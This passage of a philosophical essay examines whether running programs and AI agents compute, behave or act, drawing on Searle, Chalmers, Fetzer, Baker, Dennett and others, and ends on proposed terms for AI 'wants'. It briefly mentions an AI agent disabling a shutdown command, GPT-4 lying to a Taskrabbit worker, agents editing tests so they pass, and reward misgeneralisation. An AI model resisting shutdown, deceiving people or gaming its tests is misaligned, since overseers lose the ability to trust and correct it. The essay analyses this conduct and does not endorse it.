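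Chalmers found that this wasn't quite strict enough, because a rock containing something like a clock and a dial could pass the test for any automaton that takes no input. He therefore added that the separate parts of a program's state must correspond to separate regions of the object, each affecting the others in the right way. An object that met this condition only through clever labelling would have to grow at every step. With just three parts, it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such an object is logically possible, that it shouldn't count, and that he hasn't found the condition that would exclude it.

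An observer can choose how to label the logic gate's voltages, but its wiring limits which functions those labels can produce. If the gate has two voltage levels and an engineer can choose separately, for each of its three wires, whether high means 1, there are eight possible readings, out of 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. In all eight, one combination of inputs gives a different output from the other three. No choice of labels turns the gate into one whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, because two combinations would have to differ from the other two.

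Searle had anticipated part of this. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation, one that took causes into account, could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar. He thought this wouldn't help, because even a real causal pattern counts as a computation only when somebody uses it as one, just as a chair-shaped rock functions as a chair only when somebody sits on it. Chalmers agrees that observers can choose among several true descriptions of the same object, but he denies that they can make a false description true.

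Searle and Chalmers therefore disagree less about laptops and walls than it first appears, since both accept that the laptop has a discoverable pattern of causes. They disagree about whether such a pattern could be enough for a mind. Searle put a dilemma to the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who had defended AI against him: if syntax is purely abstract, it can't cause anything, and if the machine's physics produces the effects, the program isn't what matters. Chalmers offers a third possibility, that the organisation of causes is what matters. This organisation is physical, but different materials can share it.

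According to this reply, the first premise is true of a program, but a running process has physical effects that instructions alone do not have. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough to make anything crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a crumbly cake. A defender of Searle can answer that the crumbliness comes from the flour, and that following the same steps with wet sand would not produce it. The two sides disagree about whether minds depend on their material in the same way.

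Chalmers's position faces several difficulties. Searle imagines a man turning taps in a huge set of water pipes that copies every connection in a Chinese speaker's brain. If organisation is enough for a mind, the pipes understand Chinese. Chalmers accepts something similar about the room, where he thinks we should expect a second mind alongside Searle's. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that one object can implement several automata at once, so this view may give it several minds. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that any ordinary object matches the steps of a program's actual run over a limited time. He asks why inputs that never arrived should affect whether there was a mind during that run. These objections challenge the view that a program could be enough for a mind, but they give no reason to think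 that a wall processes words.

### What critics inferred about ability

Searle's argument sets no limit on what a computer can do. The thought experiment depends on the man in the room giving perfect answers. Ellerman wrote in 1995 that the difference between syntax and semantics puts no theoretical limit on the human behaviour that people can program, and that it gave critics no basis for saying that computers would never play championship chess. Two years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The argument also doesn't rule out an AI agent disabling a shutdown command, which the agent could do even if the word "shutdown" meant nothing to it.

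Jaeger infers that algorithms can handle only three of the seven features of general intelligence he lists: reasoning, problem solving and learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He concludes that algorithms "cannot compete with us" where problems are ill-defined, information is misleading or the solver has to change its frame of reference.

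A mathematical proof from 2026 bears on this argument. As Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on November 20. He found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

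Jaeger can accept this result, because his paper already lists "intricate mathematical proofs" among the tasks that algorithms do better than people. A proof in Lean fits his definition of a small world because it has fixed axioms, a stated target and a list of legal moves. But a small world can still be far too big to search completely, as chess is, so anything that finds a long proof has to ignore nearly all possible sequences of steps. Deciding what to ignore is very close to the problem of relevance that Jaeger says algorithms never face.

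Alpöge did some of this work. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore does not cleanly test what a model can do alone, but it is strong evidence against the idea that no algorithm can sort the relevant from the irrelevant.

Jaeger's account gets more support from less neatly defined tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, which is roughly where Jaeger's account predicts they would fail. Yet Astra averaged 65%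 against that standard and Fable 82%. These scores suggest that the models are worse than skilled people at judging what matters, but they don't fit the claim that the problem of judging what matters doesn't exist for the models.

### Why the proof does not settle the question of meaning

Even if Jaeger was wrong about what computers can do, that wouldn't show that Searle was wrong about meaning. The Chinese room argument already assumes that the program succeeds completely, so another success can't contradict it. Searle complained in 1990 that critics of AI kept naming things computers would never do, and that both they and their opponents missed the difference between simulating a mental process and having one.

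Lean shows how much a program can do by manipulating symbols alone. It checks a proof by comparing each line with fixed rules, without relying on anyone's understanding of the subject. That is partly why it is reliable, and it makes Lean about as close to Searle's man with the rule book as useful software gets. But Lean can't confirm that a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis matches what Bernhard Riemann meant in 1859. Mathematicians have to check that by reading the definitions.

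Finding the proof is different from checking it, and some people will take Claude's part in it as evidence of understanding. They may ask how else we know that anyone understands, since we judge other people by what they say and do. Searle replies that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out. Hauser thinks this lets critics hold machines to a test they never apply to each other. His complaint is reasonable, although we know that other people have brains like ours and we don't know that about Claude.

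How much evidence of understanding the proof provides depends on what meaning is. If understanding a concept is being able to use it correctly in a wide range of new problems, Claude's work on the primes is strong evidence that it understands something about them. On Rapaport's view, the rich connections among Claude's internal states could also be enough for understanding. If Dretske is right that symbols must have some relevance for whatever manipulates them, the proof is no evidence either way, because the model's weights would have stayed on their disks and its servers would have kept running even if the Riemann hypothesis had turned out to be false.

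## Whether a running program behaves

Searle's first premise, that programs consist of rules for rearranging symbols, is true of a file on a disk, and a file on a disk does nothing. Some critics make the further claim that a program does nothing even when a computer runs it. An old dispute among computer scientists helps show what would support that claim.

### Fetzer's quarrel with the verifiers

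In the late 1960s C. A. R. Hoare and others began to develop program verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a program will work as intended. Hoare held that people can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it. The philosopher James Fetzer denied this in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program is a causal model of that structure. Once the program is in a computer, it belongs to a complicated physical system, and only experience can show what a physical system will do.

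In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. It gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. A program that included this division could be faultless, and a proof of its correctness could be sound, but the process running on the chip would still give the wrong answer.

Fetzer's article provoked many angry letters. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, traced much of the dispute to the word "program", which can mean an abstract type or one of its physical instances. Proofs are about the type, but only an instance can make anything happen. Barwise thought the gap between them was smaller than is usual in applied mathematics, because people build computers and understand them well. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, calls the mathematical object a "program" and the artefact that creates signals in a machine "code".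 Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, still wonders what Fetzer was thinking, because people who verify software already know that they rely on assumptions, such as unbreakable encryption, which they have to address in some other way.

Neither side doubted that a program has effects once a computer runs it, and Fetzer's case against verification depended on this. For example, if a programmer changes "<" to ">" in code that sorts prices from lowest to highest, the laptop running it lists the highest price first. The chips and the electricity are the same in both runs, so they can't explain the difference. Levin jokes that nobody should hire a coder who thinks that only physics, and not algorithms, makes electrons move as they do.

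The argument that a program does nothing because it is a text holds for the file but, without a further premise, fails for the running process. Critics usually add that having effects isn't enough to count as doing something. When people say the sun melted the snow, they don't mean that it acted as a person does. Whether a process does more than the sun depends on what counts as behaviour.

### Changes and internal causes

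The broadest definition of behaviour comes from an early cybernetics paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. They defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. A stone rolling down a hill behaves by this definition. They knew the definition was too broad to be much use by itself, so they sorted behaviour into kinds. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise. Active behaviour may or may not have a purpose, and purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback. The stone's rolling is passive, while the behaviour of the homing torpedo that Jonas complained about is active, purposeful and guided by feedback.

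In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguished behavior from other movement by whether its cause is internal. A rat moves its paw if the cause is inside the rat, but not if somebody lifts the paw. On this account a thermostat behaves too, because a metal strip inside it bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which turns on the boiler. Dretske accepted that machines can behave, although he denied that computers add.

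Dretske treated behaving for a reason as a separate matter. An engineer connected the thermostat's metal strip to the boiler because the strip responds to temperature, so the engineer's decision explains what the thermostat does. Dretske thought an animal that learns is different, because what its inner states indicate about the world helps explain how they came to control its movements. Language models are hard to classify in these terms. Nobody connected particular states inside them to particular outputs, which makes them look more like the animal, but developers chose which outputs to reward.

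An AI agent that sends an email also has an internal cause, as long as "internal" covers the harness as well as the model.

### Baker's argument from the first person

Lynne Rudder Baker set a much higher standard. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, gives an argument with three premises, which in slightly different words are:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, a thing needs a first-person perspective that nobody can reduce to a third-person one.
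3. Machines have no such perspective.

Conclusion: machines are not agents.

Baker explains this perspective with a story about J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him in Vermont, where he works on a sheep farm with no memory of his past. When he reads in the newspaper about J. Johnson, the missing millionaire, he believes that J. Johnson is rich, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery, and the newspaper reports that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed, so he believes that he himself is rich and that J. Johnson isn't. Since he can hold either belief without the other, thinking about oneself is different from thinking about a person who happens to be oneself.

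Baker says computers have no such gap. If a computer prints "I am in state S", the "I" is just another name for the computer. She compares it with a self-defrosting refrigerator, for which defrosting itself is no different from defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself.

This is doubtful for software that works on its own computer. An operating system gives every process a number. Suppose an AI agent is running as process 4172, and its user tells it to stop any process that uses more than 10 gigabytes of memory. The agent lists the processes, finds that 4172 is over the limit and stops it, shutting itself down halfway through the job. It had accurate information about process 4172 but no record that this process was itself. A better-designed agent would first look up its own number and leave that process until last. An agent that has recorded that 4172 is over the limit is therefore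 in a different state from one that has recorded that it is itself over the limit, and the two states lead to different commands.

Baker could correctly reply that a programmer can still describe both agents in the third person, by saying that one of them has stored "4172" in a particular place. But a physiologist might hope to describe in the same way how Johnson's brain changes when he finally remembers who he is, and Baker would need to show why the physiologist's description must leave something out when the programmer's doesn't. She can't appeal to consciousness here, because she grants for the sake of argument that computers can have thoughts in a weak sense.

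She also argues that nobody could program a first-person perspective, because no rule leads to it from third-person facts. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. This shows that people can't always infer who they are from a list of facts, but it doesn't rule out a system that starts with some way of picking itself out, as people presumably do. The agent gets its number through a request that returns the number of whichever process makes it, much as "I" refers to whoever says it, so it doesn't have to work out the number from facts about process 4172.

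Another of Baker's arguments concerns a computer Q that answers questions about itself and a second computer, R. Q does well until a question calls for the word "I", then answers as if it were R. Baker says that a person who complains "I have heartburn" could be wrong about the heartburn but not about whose it is. Yet she also says that when a computer prints "I", the word always refers to that computer. If so, Q has made false statements about itself, as people also do, rather than referring to the wrong machine.

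The second premise is more convincing. Someone who intends to go home has to think of going home as something they themselves will do. The first premise is, in Baker's words, "simply a matter of definition", and this limits what the argument can prove. Baker allows that dogs do things intentionally in a weaker sense, although they can't form the thoughts that full agency requires. So by her own account a thing can do something without being a full agent. Even if all three premises are true, they don't settle whether a process behaves. Baker's conclusion is about richer kinds of action, and she says it means that computers can't lie, promise or ask a question. On this view GPT-4 did not lie to the Taskrabbit worker about its eyesight, although it made up a false claim and the worker believed it.

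### A definition taken from cells

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from bacteria instead of people. They complain that most definitions of an agent rely on words such as "goal", "sensing" and "action" that themselves need defining. They propose three conditions and think a system that meets all three is an agent.

*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by making its own membrane, whereas a gas in a bottle is bounded only by the bottle. *Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment. A kitten kept warm by its mother doesn't meet this condition, because the mother is doing the warming. *Normativity* means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the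 patient's own body but serve no such standard, so they aren't actions.

Asymmetry was the hardest to define. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and still steers. (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had classed a soaring bird's flight as passive for exactly this reason.) Statistics about which changes come first don't settle it either. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who slips off fall in almost the same way, and only a split second at the start is different. The solution that Barandiaran and colleagues chose uses three equations, in which S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment:

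dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

In the first two equations, the system and its environment each change in a way that depends on both, so the two have the same role. Both equations hold under a set of background conditions, some of which, p, the system can alter. The third equation applies only for a limited time and depends on S alone. When the diver's legs push off, they change the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then produces the rest of the movement.

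A thermostat arguably passes this part of the test, since turning on the boiler changes the conditions under which the room and the thermostat exchange heat. It fails the other two parts because its maker decided where it begins and ends, and its owner chose the temperature.

Barandiaran and colleagues think robots are usually treated as agents only because somebody put the parts together and finds the result useful. They argue that this can't be what makes something an agent, because if an agent's identity depended on an observer, the observer's identity would depend on another observer, and so on without end. But this argument shows only that some observers must have an identity that nobody gave them. A robot could still get its identity from one of those observers.

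They say that the organisation they describe is not restricted to living things, so a machine like Di Paolo's free artifact might qualify. They also allow that norms can come from outside, as social norms do, provided that the individual adopts them and that success or failure affects it. An AI agent might be said to adopt its developer's norms in training, but it is no worse off if its email bounces. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy.

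### Applying the definitions

Baker herself ruled out machines, and Barandiaran and colleagues classified the bacterium. The other entries in this table come from applying each definition as its supporters wrote it.

| Case | Any change relative to surroundings | Movement with an internal cause | Action from an intention | The three conditions of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stone rolls down a hill | Yes | No | No | No |
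| A thermostat turns on a boiler | Yes | Yes | No | No. Its boundary and its target come from people |
| A running program sorts a list | Yes | Yes | No | No. People decide what counts as sorted |
| An AI agent emails a customer | Yes | Yes | No | No. It changes its surroundings, but has no boundary of its own making and nothing to lose |
| A bacterium swims towards sugar | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

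The thermostat and the AI agent get the same answers in every column, so none of these definitions captures what most people find striking about AI agents. An AI agent can write a different email for every customer, try again when one bounces and look up a missing address, while a thermostat responds to one quantity in one way. Describing that difference requires comparing the range and flexibility of what the two systems do.

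*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) proposes a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. Under its definition, an agent's actions and goals depend on its environment, its repertoire of possible responses, and its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions then change all three. A cat that has taken to pushing glasses off tables meets this standard, but a Mars rover doesn't, because people decide whether and how it explores.

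Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also think that single-celled organisms react to things such as light in ways common to their kind, not ways they have learned as individuals. The bacterium is therefore a prime example of an agent in one theory and falls short of being one in another, although supporters of both theories could agree on everything it does.

They judged that the language models of the time were not yet agents. They thought the way forward might be to combine two existing designs, one for simulated characters with memories and the other, Coscientist, which uses a language model with modules for scientific work. AI agents that keep notes between sessions and use tools have since become ordinary products. These come closer to the threshold for agency, though a user or company still gives them their jobs.

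### Predicting programs by their goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would ask which description helps us predict a system, and he distinguished three ways of predicting. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics, as for a falling stone. We take the design stance when we assume that a thing will work as its maker intended, so we don't need to open an alarm clock to predict that it will ring at seven. We take the intentional stance when we treat a thing as having beliefs and desires and work out what it ought to do given them. Chess players do this when they assume that a program will see a threat to its queen and try to save her.

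For Dennett, the intentional stance is worth adopting when it predicts things that we couldn't easily predict otherwise. He pointed out that we could credit a lectern with a desire to stay where it is, but we would learn nothing, because we could already predict that it would stay there. This standard is a little stricter than Baker makes it sound in a footnote, which summarises Dennett's view as allowing us to describe any system as having beliefs and desires if that is convenient.

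By this standard, we don't need to attribute beliefs to a short sorting program, because anyone who can read the code can predict the result. The intentional stance is more useful for predicting what an AI agent will do. Nobody can trace a day of the agent's work through billions of weights, but a programmer who assumes that it "wants" the tests to pass can predict that it will edit the faulty code, and with experience may also predict that it will sometimes edit the tests.

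Dennett's intentional stance can mislead in the same way as borrowed words. For instance, someone who correctly predicts an agent's next command might then expect the agent to be disappointed when the command fails. Baker has a more basic disagreement with Dennett. She says that we *must* describe people in first-person terms to understand them, but that doing so is optional for machines. Dennett doesn't think there is a further fact that separates people from machines in this way.

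Levin arranges systems along a "spectrum of persuadability", from a mechanical clock through a thermostat and a dog to a person. To change what these systems do, people rewire the clock, reset the thermostat, train the dog and give the person reasons. Levin adapted one of his diagrams of this spectrum from the 1943 paper. An AI agent is hard to place on the spectrum because giving it written reasons often changes what it does, and so does retraining its weights.

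In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues turned this practical attitude into a research programme. In their *Nature* article *Machine behaviour*, they proposed studying AI systems as biologists study animals, by observing and experimenting on them as well as examining their insides. They borrowed four questions from the zoologist Niko Tinbergen. Applied to the email, the questions are how the model produces its wording, how training led it to do so, what purpose the wording serves for the people who deploy the model, and which earlier systems the model inherited the habit from. They also wanted researchers to study groups of machines, and machines together with people.

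Some later work studies people and machines together. In 2025 Nils Köbis, Rahwan and others published experiments in which people earned more by reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than one in five were honest when they could have a machine report for them and tell it how far to favour profit over accuracy. Nobody could find this by reading the machine's code, because it depends largely on what people are willing to ask for when they don't have to say it outright.

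Researchers can measure how often a model falsifies accounts, and compare copies from different stages of training, without assuming that machines have intentions. They can do this even if they agree with Baker that a model never acts. But observing outputs is not enough to show that a system is an agent as Barandiaran and colleagues defined the term in 2009. They say that such a claim is much better supported when it rests on a study of the system's organisation.

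### Numbers that sort themselves

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for unexpected abilities in programs of a few lines. They adapted three sorting methods commonly taught to computing students. Normally one procedure moves all the numbers in a list, but they gave each number its own copy of the rules to control its moves, as a rough model of cells finding their places in an embryo.

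In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. In insertion sort, a number moves left past a larger neighbour once everything further left is in order. In selection sort, each number has a target position, at first the far left. If the number there is larger, the two swap. Otherwise, the target moves one place to the right.

All three versions sorted lists of 100 numbers. Bubble sort took an average of 2,449 swaps, insertion sort 2,483, and a random mixture of the two 2,476. Anyone could have predicted these averages by hand from the code. A list of 100 numbers contains 4,950 pairs, and in a random list half of them, or 2,475, are in the wrong order on average. Each swap between neighbours corrects exactly one pair, so sorting the list takes about 2,475 swaps on average.

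The researchers then "froze" some numbers so that they could not start a swap. With one frozen number that others could still move, bubble sort made no errors. This follows from the rules too, because in every pair of neighbours at least one number can still start the swap. With three such numbers, bubble sort left an average of 2.64 errors. When the others could not move the frozen numbers either, selection sort made the fewest errors, with 2.91 for three frozen numbers against 5.37 for bubble sort. The self-moving versions made fewer errors than the traditional ones throughout, which is useful for an engineer with unreliable parts.

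The more surprising claim is that the numbers show "delayed gratification", meaning that they move away from the goal for a while in order to get round an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues measured progress by the share of numbers that are larger than the one on their left, counting the first number as correct. They looked for dips in this share that a larger gain followed. A list of four numbers shows what such a dip can amount to:

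| List during bubble sort | Share in order, by the researchers' measure | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

The first swap lowers the researchers' score from 75% to 50%, but it also corrects a pair. The number of wrong pairs falls steadily as the list is sorted, so the program meets no obstacle and takes no detour, even though the score sometimes drops.

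Zhang and colleagues anticipated another objection, that a number moving at random would also move backward sometimes, so they checked whether the effect grew as they added obstacles. For bubble sort, the score for delayed gratification rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three, and for insertion sort it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. This is good evidence against random movement. But in bubble sort every swap corrects a pair whether or not other numbers are frozen, so the rise doesn't show that any number gave up progress for a later gain. "Dip-and-recovery score" would have been a safer name than "delayed gratification".

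In another experiment, the researchers mixed numbers that followed different rules. The rules had no way to take into account which rule another number followed, yet numbers with the same rule tended to cluster partway through the sort. The researchers tracked the share of numbers whose left-hand neighbour followed the same rule, which was about half at the start and end of the sort. As a control, they repeated the test with numbers that had different labels but all followed the same rule.

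| Mixture | Highest share, different rules | Highest share, identical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The control matters because even meaningless labels will bunch up by chance at some point in a long run. The clustering is real but smaller than a comparison with one half suggests.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that speed was the cause. Selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps, so its numbers would reach their places sooner and arrive together. To test this, they used lists with ten copies of each number from 1 to 10, so that clusters would not have to break up at the end. The mixtures that included selection sort stayed clustered, with final shares of 0.65 and 0.70, while the mixture of bubble and insertion sort peaked early. The researchers accept that speed can explain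 this. Cyclists and pedestrians who leave a concert together soon separate into groups, even if they have no preference for each other's company. Even so, Zhang and colleagues write of numbers "preferring to associate with their 'kin'", a clear example of what McDermott called a wishful mnemonic.

They also write that "there is no magic here" and that everything follows in some way from the rules. The code therefore implies the results, but they went beyond what its authors had expected, which is a good reason to experiment even on simple programs. Levin's statement that algorithms go on "side-quests" suggests that they do more than their code implies, which the sorting study doesn't support.

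The process does go beyond the text in one modest respect. The researchers ran each number as a separate thread, and the operating system decides when each thread runs. The same code can therefore take the same list through different arrangements to the same result. Finding out which arrangements occurred requires looking at the process, as Fetzer would have said.

### Doing without the word

Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is about words by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Suppose an AI agent at an online shop emails the wrong customer a promise of a refund, and nobody may say that it "behaved", "acted" or "did" anything. A follower of Baker and a follower of Rahwan can still agree that the email went out, that no employee wrote it, that a different complaint would have led to a different reply, and that the cause lay in the weights,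 the instructions and the text of the conversation. On these points, the dispute over whether the process behaves is almost entirely about the word. The claim that "a program does nothing" is false if it means that a process has no effects that depend on its internal states.

Some disagreements remain after the ban. One is whether the agent can pick itself out, as Johnson couldn't, and experiments like the one with process 4172 bear on it. Another is whether anything in the agent's organisation makes a wrong refund a failure for the agent as well as for the shop, and there is good reason to think nothing in present software does. A third is whether a system could have intentions without being conscious, which is a philosophical question that a log of emails can't answer.

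The word "behave" still matters in practice, because a manager who hears that software "does nothing" may see no need to limit which emails it can send.

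## Proposed vocabularies for artificial agents

Saying that software "does nothing" makes it sound harmless, while saying that it "wants to survive" suggests that it fears death. Writers who dislike both descriptions have proposed replacements. Some drop the old words, while others give them a fixed definition, describe the software as playing a part, or coin new terms. A good replacement should help people predict what the software will do, avoid implying things that nobody has shown, and be easy enough that people will use it.

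### Dropping the old words

Jaeger proposes replacing "AI agent" with "algorithm" and renaming the field of AI "algorithmic mimicry". Jaeger objects to "agent" because it has two meanings. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* defines a software agent as a program that acts "on behalf of an individual or an organization", much as an estate agent acts for a seller. In biology, an agent acts on its own behalf, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. Jaeger thinks people shift from the first meaning to the second without noticing.

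"Algorithm" is a poor substitute for biological terms because it covers long division and ten-line sorting programs as well as software that edits files all day without supervision. A hospital administrator who reads that "an algorithm has access to patient records" can't tell whether it will fetch the records a doctor asks for or search for records by itself. "Mimicry" is also a biological word, and it suggests gaining by deception, as when birds leave a harmless hoverfly alone because it looks like a wasp. It also doesn't fit software that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, since that software isn't imitating anyone.

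Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the term "artificial intelligence", which in her view has never referred to one kind of technology. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. They needed a label for topics as different as programming languages and artificial neurons, and wanted to distance themselves from Wiener's cybernetics. Today the term covers chess programs, transcription, face matching and chatbots, as well as software that supposedly detects criminals from facial photographs. When people credit all of this to one thing called AI, it seems able to learn anything, and success with proteins makes the criminal detector look more plausible.

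Bender proposes no new name, but her argument implies that writers should name the particular technology or say what they mean by AI. This takes a few more words and often works. "Face-matching software misidentified a customer" is more informative than "AI misidentified a customer". The advice helps least with chatbots. Bender describes the technologies as separate systems, each built for a purpose. But one language model can translate a letter, write a program and suggest a chess move, so calling it a language model doesn't specify most of what it will do.

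Others would drop only the word "want". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025). He had no doubt that a sentient AI intent on destroying humanity could do it, but he questioned whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

### Keeping "want" and defining it

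In 1979, McCarthy proposed that we may credit a machine with beliefs or wants when doing so "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) quotes this passage and discusses a language model that makes up names for parts of a diagram, including "Marion Starlight". If we suppose the model intends the name for one particular part, we can predict its answers to further questions about Marion Starlight, as we could with a person who had made up the name.

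The mathematician Timothy Gowers now holds a similar position. In a conversation with Yudkowsky recorded in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI could want to kill everyone only if it had wants, which he doubted. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now defines wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", which systems show as a result of their training. He explicitly leaves out felt urges. On this definition, he puts the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%".

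In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung quotes the definition and uses the history of English to defend it. "Want" meant "lack" in the 13th century and "need" by the 15th, as in "the motor wants a tune-up". It came to mean "desire" only in the 18th. People still say that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, without working out what the cat feels.

The definition matters because Gowers uses it to break the risk of extinction into three parts. In Cheung's summary, *W* stands for AI having any wants at all, *K* for our deaths being among them, and *A* for AI being capable of killing us:

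P(doom) = P(*W*) × P(*K* given *W*) × P(*A* given *K* and *W*)

If a critic insists that wanting requires feeling and puts P(*W*) at 1%, the product can't exceed 1%, but nobody is any safer. The formula now leaves out every machine that pursues an aim without feeling anything, and the critic would need a second formula for those. Gowers's broad definition avoids this mistake, but it makes P(*W*) almost automatically close to 1, so being certain that an agent wants something is no evidence about the second factor. For example, an agent's "wanting" to pass a test, in this sense, doesn't suggest that it wants to kill anyone.

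Cheung also treats what trained models want as nearly settled, because a model trained with a reward becomes very good at getting it. This inference is hasty, since the agent that learned to collect keys and ignore chests had been rewarded for opening chests. Applying Gowers's definition requires experiments to find out which aim the behaviour fulfils.

### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

Chalmers adds the prefix "quasi-" to words for mental states. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it, and quasi-desire is defined in the same way. Some philosophers, called interpretivists, hold that being interpretable like this is all there is to having a belief. Chalmers uses their definition without making that claim, so people who think that language models believe nothing can still use his terms. For example, if a model quasi-believes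 that a script will run on Windows, a programmer can predict, without needing a theory of mind, that the model will separate folder names with backslashes.

Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the rooms it cleans, quasi-believes that a flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the terms helpful but thinks that a word which fits a Roomba, or ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, doesn't capture what is different about language models. But the same word can apply to a Roomba and a language model without hiding the difference, because we can still say that the Roomba's quasi-beliefs are about one floor plan, while a chatbot's are about nearly everything that people write about.

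Congdon's other, more damaging objection is that a model's quasi-beliefs may reverse at once if a user tells it to act as a villain, so it is hard to see them as states of the model. Chalmers can reply that they belong to the thread of a conversation, and that a new instruction changes the thread. This reply is consistent, but it makes the terms less useful, because knowing what a model quasi-desires in one conversation may not help much to predict what it quasi-desires in the next. Congdon thinks preferences that persist across conversations, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, are fairly rare.

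Congdon suggests replacing "believe" and "desire" with "predict" and "steer", the terms Yudkowsky and Soares use in their book. "Steer" has the advantage that people can test it. If an agent steers towards a result, it should still get there when someone puts an obstacle in its way.

The prefix "quasi-" is also easy to misread. "The model quasi-believes it" is meant to leave open whether the model really believes it, but many readers will take it to mean that the model doesn't. That claim doesn't follow from Chalmers's definition and needs a separate argument.

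### Describing the software as playing a part

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character. People could then keep using words such as "believes" and "lies" for the character without applying them to the model.

A human actor normally knows what the part is. Shanahan and his colleagues used the game of twenty questions to show how a language model differs. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of one, but if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies just as well. Shanahan and his colleagues concluded that the model doesn't start with a single character. Many characters are possible at first, and the conversation gradually narrows them down.

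Generating an answer repeatedly can also help distinguish between the different behaviors people call lying. If a chatbot gives a different false answer each time, it is probably making them up. If it always gives the same false answer, it may have learned something wrong or outdated. If it answers correctly in most settings but falsely when told to sell something, "playing a deceptive salesman" is a fair description.

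Shanahan has since looked for terms that suit these systems better. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) calls them "mind-like entities" and points out that philosophers have discussed minds without bodies before, as in Thomas Aquinas's detailed enquiry into angels. The paper asks whether any conception of consciousness could fit something so unlike an animal.

Describing software as a character can make it sound as harmless as a novel. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* argues that Frodo has no effect on anyone, because Tolkien's story moves readers and Frodo himself does not, whereas a language model responds to the particular words a user types. It therefore prefers "virtual" to "fictional". Shanahan and his colleagues had also warned that a chatbot role-playing a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a person under serious threat.

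### Coining new terms

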